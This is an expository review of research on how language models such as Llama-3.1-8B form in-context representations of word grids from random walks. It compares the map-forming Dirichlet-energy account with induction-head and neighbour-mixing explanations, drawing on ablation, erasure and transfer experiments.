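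Park and colleagues then averaged the residual stream over each word's recent appearances, which gave one vector per word. They plotted these vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. When the walk was long enough, the plot resembled the grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. Walks on rings and hexagonal grids also produced plots resembling those shapes, and other Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

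The effect was only partial for words that already have a strong order. When the researchers shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the first two components still showed the ordinary order of the week, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model learned to predict the new neighbours well.

To measure how well the vectors fit the grid, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

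$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose four words stand in a row, in the order apple, car, bird, water, and each has a single number instead of a vector:

| Apple | Car | Bird | Water | Energy | Energy divided by the total for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
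| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 28 | 0.70 |

In the first row of the table, each of the three neighbouring pairs contributes 1, and the formula counts every pair twice. The last column is useful because a model could also lower the energy by shrinking all its vectors. Random arrangements of these numbers average 0.5 in that column, since three of the six possible pairs are neighbours.

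In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the grid and then uses it to make valid predictions. They proposed that an internal process in the model minimizes the energy.

### Recalling pairs of words

A model can do this task without a map of the grid. Every word that has followed "apple" in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction circuit that copies one of those words will always make a valid prediction.

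Park and colleagues considered a version of this explanation and rejected it. They calculated how accurate a model would be if it predicted perfectly for every word it had already seen and failed on all others. With $n$ words, drawn at random $l$ times, the expected accuracy is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

For 50 words, this is 0.64 after 50 draws and 0.98 after 200. The model's accuracy followed a different curve, rising slowly at first and then faster. A curve that requires each word to be seen twice did not fit the accuracy either.

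However, this calculation rules out only a memory that works perfectly after one or two sightings. Induction heads can have a much weaker effect after so few. In the small models that D'Angelo and colleagues studied, attention to the start marker acted like imaginary observations, so a few real matches changed the predictions only modestly. In a language model, the matches also have to outweigh what it learned from ordinary text, where "bird" is unlikely to follow "apple". Recall could therefore improve gradually as matches accumulate.

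Andy Arditi tested the recall explanation directly in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Arditi ranked all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they behaved like induction heads or previous-token heads on repeated random tokens. Setting the outputs of the top heads to zero had these effects on the 4×4 grid task:

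| Heads removed | Accuracy late in the walk | Grid in the PCA drawing |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still clear |
| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

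In the fourth row, the grid was still there, but the model had lost most of its ability to predict neighbours. So whatever produces the grid is not enough for good predictions, and the model also needs its induction heads.

The last row is harder to interpret because both explanations predict it. Removing previous-token heads also removes the tags that the induction heads match on, which would lower accuracy even if the model did not use the grid. If the model did use the grid, losing it would also lower accuracy.

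Without its top 32 induction heads, the model still improved as the walk got longer, but its accuracy stopped rising without its top previous-token heads. The remaining improvement in the first case could come from weaker induction heads or from another mechanism that depends on previous-token heads.

### How mixing neighbours draws a map

Arditi also proposed an explanation for the drawing. In a random walk, the word that a previous-token head copies into each position is always a neighbour of the word there. Averaging over many visits to "apple" therefore gives a vector for "apple" plus a mixture of its neighbours:

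$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $e_i$ is the original vector for word $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors with 4,096 entries each and applied this formula once. PCA showed no structure in the original vectors, but it showed a clear 4×4 grid in the mixed ones.

The arithmetic is simplest on a ring of ten words, where every word has two neighbours. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular, so treat them as exactly perpendicular with length 1. Each mixed vector consists of the word itself plus half of each neighbour. The squared distances between words change as follows:

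| Distance around the ring | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 2 | 1 |
| Two steps | 2 | 2.5 |
| Three or more steps | 2 | 3 |

The Dirichlet energy falls from 0.22 to 0.09 of the total for all pairs. Averaging each word with its neighbours is enough to lower it without a search for the right structure.

Mixing affects only words that are close together, so it may seem surprising that PCA recovers the whole ring. We can describe any set of values on the ring as a sum of waves. If a wave goes around the ring $k$ times, the average of a word's two neighbours is $\cos(2\pi k/10)$ times the word's own value. Mixing therefore multiplies the wave by

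$$1 + \cos\frac{2\pi k}{10}.$$

Mixing multiplies the slowest waves, with $k = 1$, by 1.81 and removes the fastest, in which neighbours have opposite values. PCA removes the part that is the same for all words, so the first two components are the slowest waves, the sine and cosine of a word's angle around the ring. Plotting one against the other gives a circle. These two components account for 22% of the variation before mixing and 60% after.

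Park and colleagues proved that if a model's vectors minimize the Dirichlet energy without collapsing to fewer dimensions, their first two principal components are the slowest waves on the graph. This explains why minimizing the energy would produce a recognizable grid. But a recognizable grid doesn't imply that the model minimizes the energy, since one round of mixing produces much the same picture.

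Individual activations in Llama-3.1-8B also showed signs of mixing the current word with the previous one. For example, the activation for "math" tended to lie between the average positions of "plane" and "math" in the drawing when it followed "plane", and between those of "egg" and "math" when it followed "egg".

Arditi's model leaves out a lot. A real previous-token head passes the preceding word's vector through a narrow linear map, which cannot copy all of it and could change the information substantially. The language model also has many heads and MLPs, which process the result repeatedly over 32 layers.

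Another difficulty is that previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only late in the walk. Having more visits to average over can't fully explain the delay, because Park and colleagues averaged over a recent window of fixed size.

Arditi suggests that *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) may have a more complete explanation. In its theory, attention repeatedly averages each word's vector with those of related words, such as its neighbours, from across the prompt. The vectors for each word converge as the prompt gets longer, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of words read. Each further layer smooths the vectors again, which strengthens the slow waves relative to the fast ones.

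Yang and colleagues assume these attention patterns instead of deriving them, though they report that the assumption accounts for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models. Heads that read neighbours from across the prompt would behave much like induction heads. The grid remained after the 32 strongest induction heads were removed, so if this theory is right, other heads must do much of the averaging.

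### Editing the grid directions

Even if the grid is a by-product of one computation, the model may still use it in another. Park and colleagues ran a small test of whether it does in an appendix. They changed the first two principal components of the current word's activation to match those of another word, which moved it to a different place in the drawing. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%.

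*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Jack Ransome, 2026) instead removed the grid from the activations. Ransome repeated the experiment ten times with the same layout, combined the resulting drawings into a three-dimensional subspace, and erased that subspace. Average accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, compared with 89.7% after erasing a random subspace of the same size.

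Removing 32 of the heads that Ransome calls copy heads reduced accuracy to 28%. Judging by the figure, these appear to be the previous-token heads in Arditi's experiment. Erasing the subspace as well reduced accuracy to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads help, but not all of it.

Both experiments show that the model uses information in these directions, but that information may not be a map. The principal components also distinguish the words from one another. If an edit makes the representation of "apple" more like that of "sand", an induction head may retrieve words that followed "sand", and the prediction will move to that part of the grid. Erasing the directions could also make the words harder to tell apart.

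In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that Llama-3.1-8B combines recall with a representation of the whole graph. They gave it prompts that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. In evenly mixed prompts, they found both layouts in perpendicular subspaces of the activations. They say an induction circuit would instead produce a single blend of the two.

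This isn't strong evidence against mixing. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, and averaging a word with both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours could also leave traces of both layouts. The study doesn't compare its results with a simulation of neighbour mixing. The Dirichlet energy for the ring also rose slightly, from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 with a long one, although a better fit to the ring should have lowered it.

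They also took the activation at the end of a walk on one graph and inserted it at the end of a walk on the other. In layer 30 of 32, this transferred 99% of the preference for one graph's neighbours over the other's. An activation this late in the network therefore contains almost the whole prediction, however the model computed it.

The inserted activations even raised the scores of neighbours that had never followed or preceded the current word in the second prompt. But the model had produced those activations while reading the first prompt, where it could have seen these pairs, so recall explains this result too.

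Kowalyshyn and colleagues also took the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it to the model's activations as it read a ring walk. This produced 45% of the full change in preference, while adding random directions had almost no effect. The effect was much weaker for neighbouring pairs that did not appear in the ring prompt. The model may therefore have a general signal for which graph it is reading, but which pairs appear in the prompt still seems to matter.

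### Predicting transitions missing from the prompt

Recall would fail on a transition that was missing from the prompt. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) attempted to test this with Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They arranged 36 words on a 6×6 grid, used prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, and added a five-word walk to each prompt. No four consecutive words from that walk had appeared earlier in the prompt.

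With a long prompt, the model gave higher scores to neighbours than to other words at each step of the new walk. In another version, the researchers included the same five-word walk once near the beginning of the prompt. The scores hardly changed, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model was using a learned representation of the grid in addition to copying.

But this test doesn't rule out recall of single pairs. The grid has 60 connections that the walker can cross in either direction, so there are 120 possible pairs of consecutive words. In a walk of 1,024 words, each pair occurs about 8.5 times on average. A new five-word walk almost always consists of pairs that have already appeared, and an ordinary induction circuit needs only the current word. Including the walk once more would add about one example of each of its pairs to the eight or so already there, so we would expect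 little change.

Hosseini and colleagues ran a stricter test with a hidden 4×4 grid. Each place on the grid had four words instead of one, and the walker produced one of the four at random on each visit. The researchers left certain pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the prompt, then tested the model on those pairs.

The model still gave higher scores to words from neighbouring places. The gap in scores was much larger than with a short prompt, but smaller than for transitions that could have appeared in the prompt. Recall of exact pairs can't explain this result, since these pairs had never occurred.

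Fuzzy matching might predict a word that has never followed the current one in the prompt, because the four words at each place were similar in meaning. For example, one place might have "rain", "snow", "wind" and "cloud", and a neighbouring place might have four foods. Suppose "bread" never follows "rain" in the prompt, but it does follow "snow", "wind" and "cloud". An induction head that treats these words as similar to "rain" will raise the score of "bread" after "rain".

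There are enough examples for this to work. The hidden grid allows 768 pairs of consecutive words, and a prompt of 2,048 words contains each of them about 2.7 times. "Bread" therefore follows the three other weather words about eight times in total. Suppose a match on a similar word gets half as much attention as an exact match, a ratio chosen only for illustration:

| Candidate after "rain" | Exact matches | Similar matches | Total weight |
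|---|---|---|---|
| A food that has followed "rain" | 2.7 | 8, at half weight | 6.7 |
| "Bread", which has not | 0 | 8, at half weight | 4.0 |
| A word from a distant place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This puts the withheld word between the other two, the order Hosseini and colleagues found. Similarity among the foods could help further. If "rice" and "soup" have followed "rain", recalling them may also raise the score of "bread".

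Repeating the experiment with unrelated words at each place would rule out help from their ordinary meanings, but not fuzzy matching altogether. "Rain" and "snow" appear next to the same words in the prompt, so neighbour mixing could make their activations similar even if they had nothing else in common. A later induction head could then match on that similarity. If so, the model would infer a missing transition by composing heads, using a feature computed from the prompt. This is close to what the larger hypothesis about stacked induction heads proposes. Hosseini and colleagues did not remove or alter any heads, so their results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

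The researchers mainly studied the shape of the path that the activations trace from one word to the next. In the middle layers, this path bent less as the prompt got longer, and across five prompt lengths its straightness correlated almost perfectly with the scores of neighbouring words. The answers in question-and-answer tasks showed no such consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that language models use different methods for continuing a sequence and for applying a rule.

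### Using the map for another task

Predicting the next word of a walk may be a poor test of whether a model has a map, since it's enough to know which pairs of words appear next to each other. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could use the layout for another task. They tested OLMo-2-13b and three sizes of Gemma 3 on words arranged in grids and lines. As before, the activations came to reflect the layout.

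The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared. The models usually predicted a valid next word when the walk was at the start of their own reply. When the same walk was in the user's message, with an instruction to predict the next word, they did much worse. The models' activations fitted the layout about equally well in both cases.

This is roughly what we would expect if the models relied on induction. When the walk is in the reply, its last word is the current token, and an induction head can look for earlier copies of it. When the walk is in the user's message, formatting tokens come between its last word and the reply, so the model first has to retrieve that word, which an ordinary induction circuit doesn't do.

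In the second experiment, the model read a walk and then several pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two steps down". It then had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was generally low. On the 4×4 grid, it was about 40% for one-step and two-step rules.

Even 40% may overstate how well the models used the map. For the one-step rule, a model that picks a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33.3% of the time. For the two-step rule, a model could rule out words already used in the examples. Only eight pairs of words fit this rule on a 4×4 grid, and each of the 16 words appears in exactly one pair. The prompt gave six of these pairs as examples. If they were all different, they used 12 words and the question used another, so a model guessing among the remaining three would also be right 33% of the time.

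The models could often work out the rule when they were given the layout. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid. Giving the models longer walks, or two earlier rounds of walks and examples that used the same layout, did not help.

The words' activations fitted the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk, which may help explain what went wrong. The models seem to have represented the layout while reading the walk but carried only part of it over to the examples. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert if researchers can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task at hand, and they found the grid representations largely inert.

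They also tested four models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some of these did much better than the smaller models on lines of words, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates, which shows they could infer and apply the rule.

The researchers then asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Most answers mentioned a grid of the right size, but the test didn't check whether the models had put the words in the right places. Telling the reasoning models that the words formed a 4×4 or 5×5 grid improved their accuracy on the rules but didn't make it perfect.

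The effect of written reasoning on accuracy was unclear. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning generally made it less accurate, but turning reasoning off in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much more accurate. All of these models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to the much stronger models released since.

### Demonstrations from other grids

Models can learn from examples in the prompt to make better use of the layout. In a similar task on Matsutani and colleagues' grids of fruit names, models had to move two steps to the right. Before the main problem, the prompt contained up to 32 solved problems, each with its own walk and arrangement of the fruits, so the model couldn't copy the layout from an earlier problem.

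These demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models, which came from seven families. The researchers studied three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on five layouts. More demonstrations generally helped, with diminishing returns. Demonstrations helped even when their walks came from a graph of a different shape, so the model may partly learn what kind of problem it has to solve.

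The demonstrations did not improve the encoding of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations during the final walk to detect which fruits were neighbours. The probes were about as accurate with no demonstrations as with many, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

However, the encoding of the grid moved, so probes trained on activations from prompts with demonstrations of the rule failed to recover the grid from prompts without them. The average activation also shifted in a direction almost perpendicular to the subspace that held the grid. Two other changes suggest that the layout had become easier to use. The encoding of the fruits in the demonstrations fitted the grid better, and attention from the end of the prompt to the walk was relatively higher in the middle and later layers.

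To test whether the models used the encoding, the researchers ran 20 rounds of their erasure test on the words of the final walk. The gap between the damage from erasing the grid and from erasing unrelated directions was larger when the prompt included demonstrations. They measured damage relative to the model's original probability for the right answer, so the larger gap doesn't simply come from the model having more accuracy to lose.

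This is the best evidence so far that a general language model can use a layout it has inferred from a prompt, but how much the layout contributes is uncertain. Matsutani and colleagues say that the models only partly use the representation and that demonstrations also teach shortcuts, such as eliminating fruits that have already appeared. Erasing random directions is also a fairly weak comparison, because most directions have little to do with the task. Erasing other information that the model needs would be a stricter one.

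The experiment also doesn't show how the model finds the answer. Recalling a single pair of adjacent words covers only one step, but two lookups in a row can narrow the choice. On a square grid, two moves from a corner lead back to the corner, to the word diagonally next to it, or to a word two steps along either side. The model still has to use the examples of the rule to work out which of these is "two steps to the right".

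It could do so by reading approximate coordinates from the activations, or by following links between words and comparing them with the links in the examples. Erasing the grid could harm either method, because the mixed-in neighbours that produce the grid also record the links. Arditi's ablations show that induction heads matter for predicting the next word, but neither Lepori and colleagues nor Matsutani and colleagues report removing them in the task with rules. Removing them with and without demonstrations would show whether the improvement depends on matching heads.
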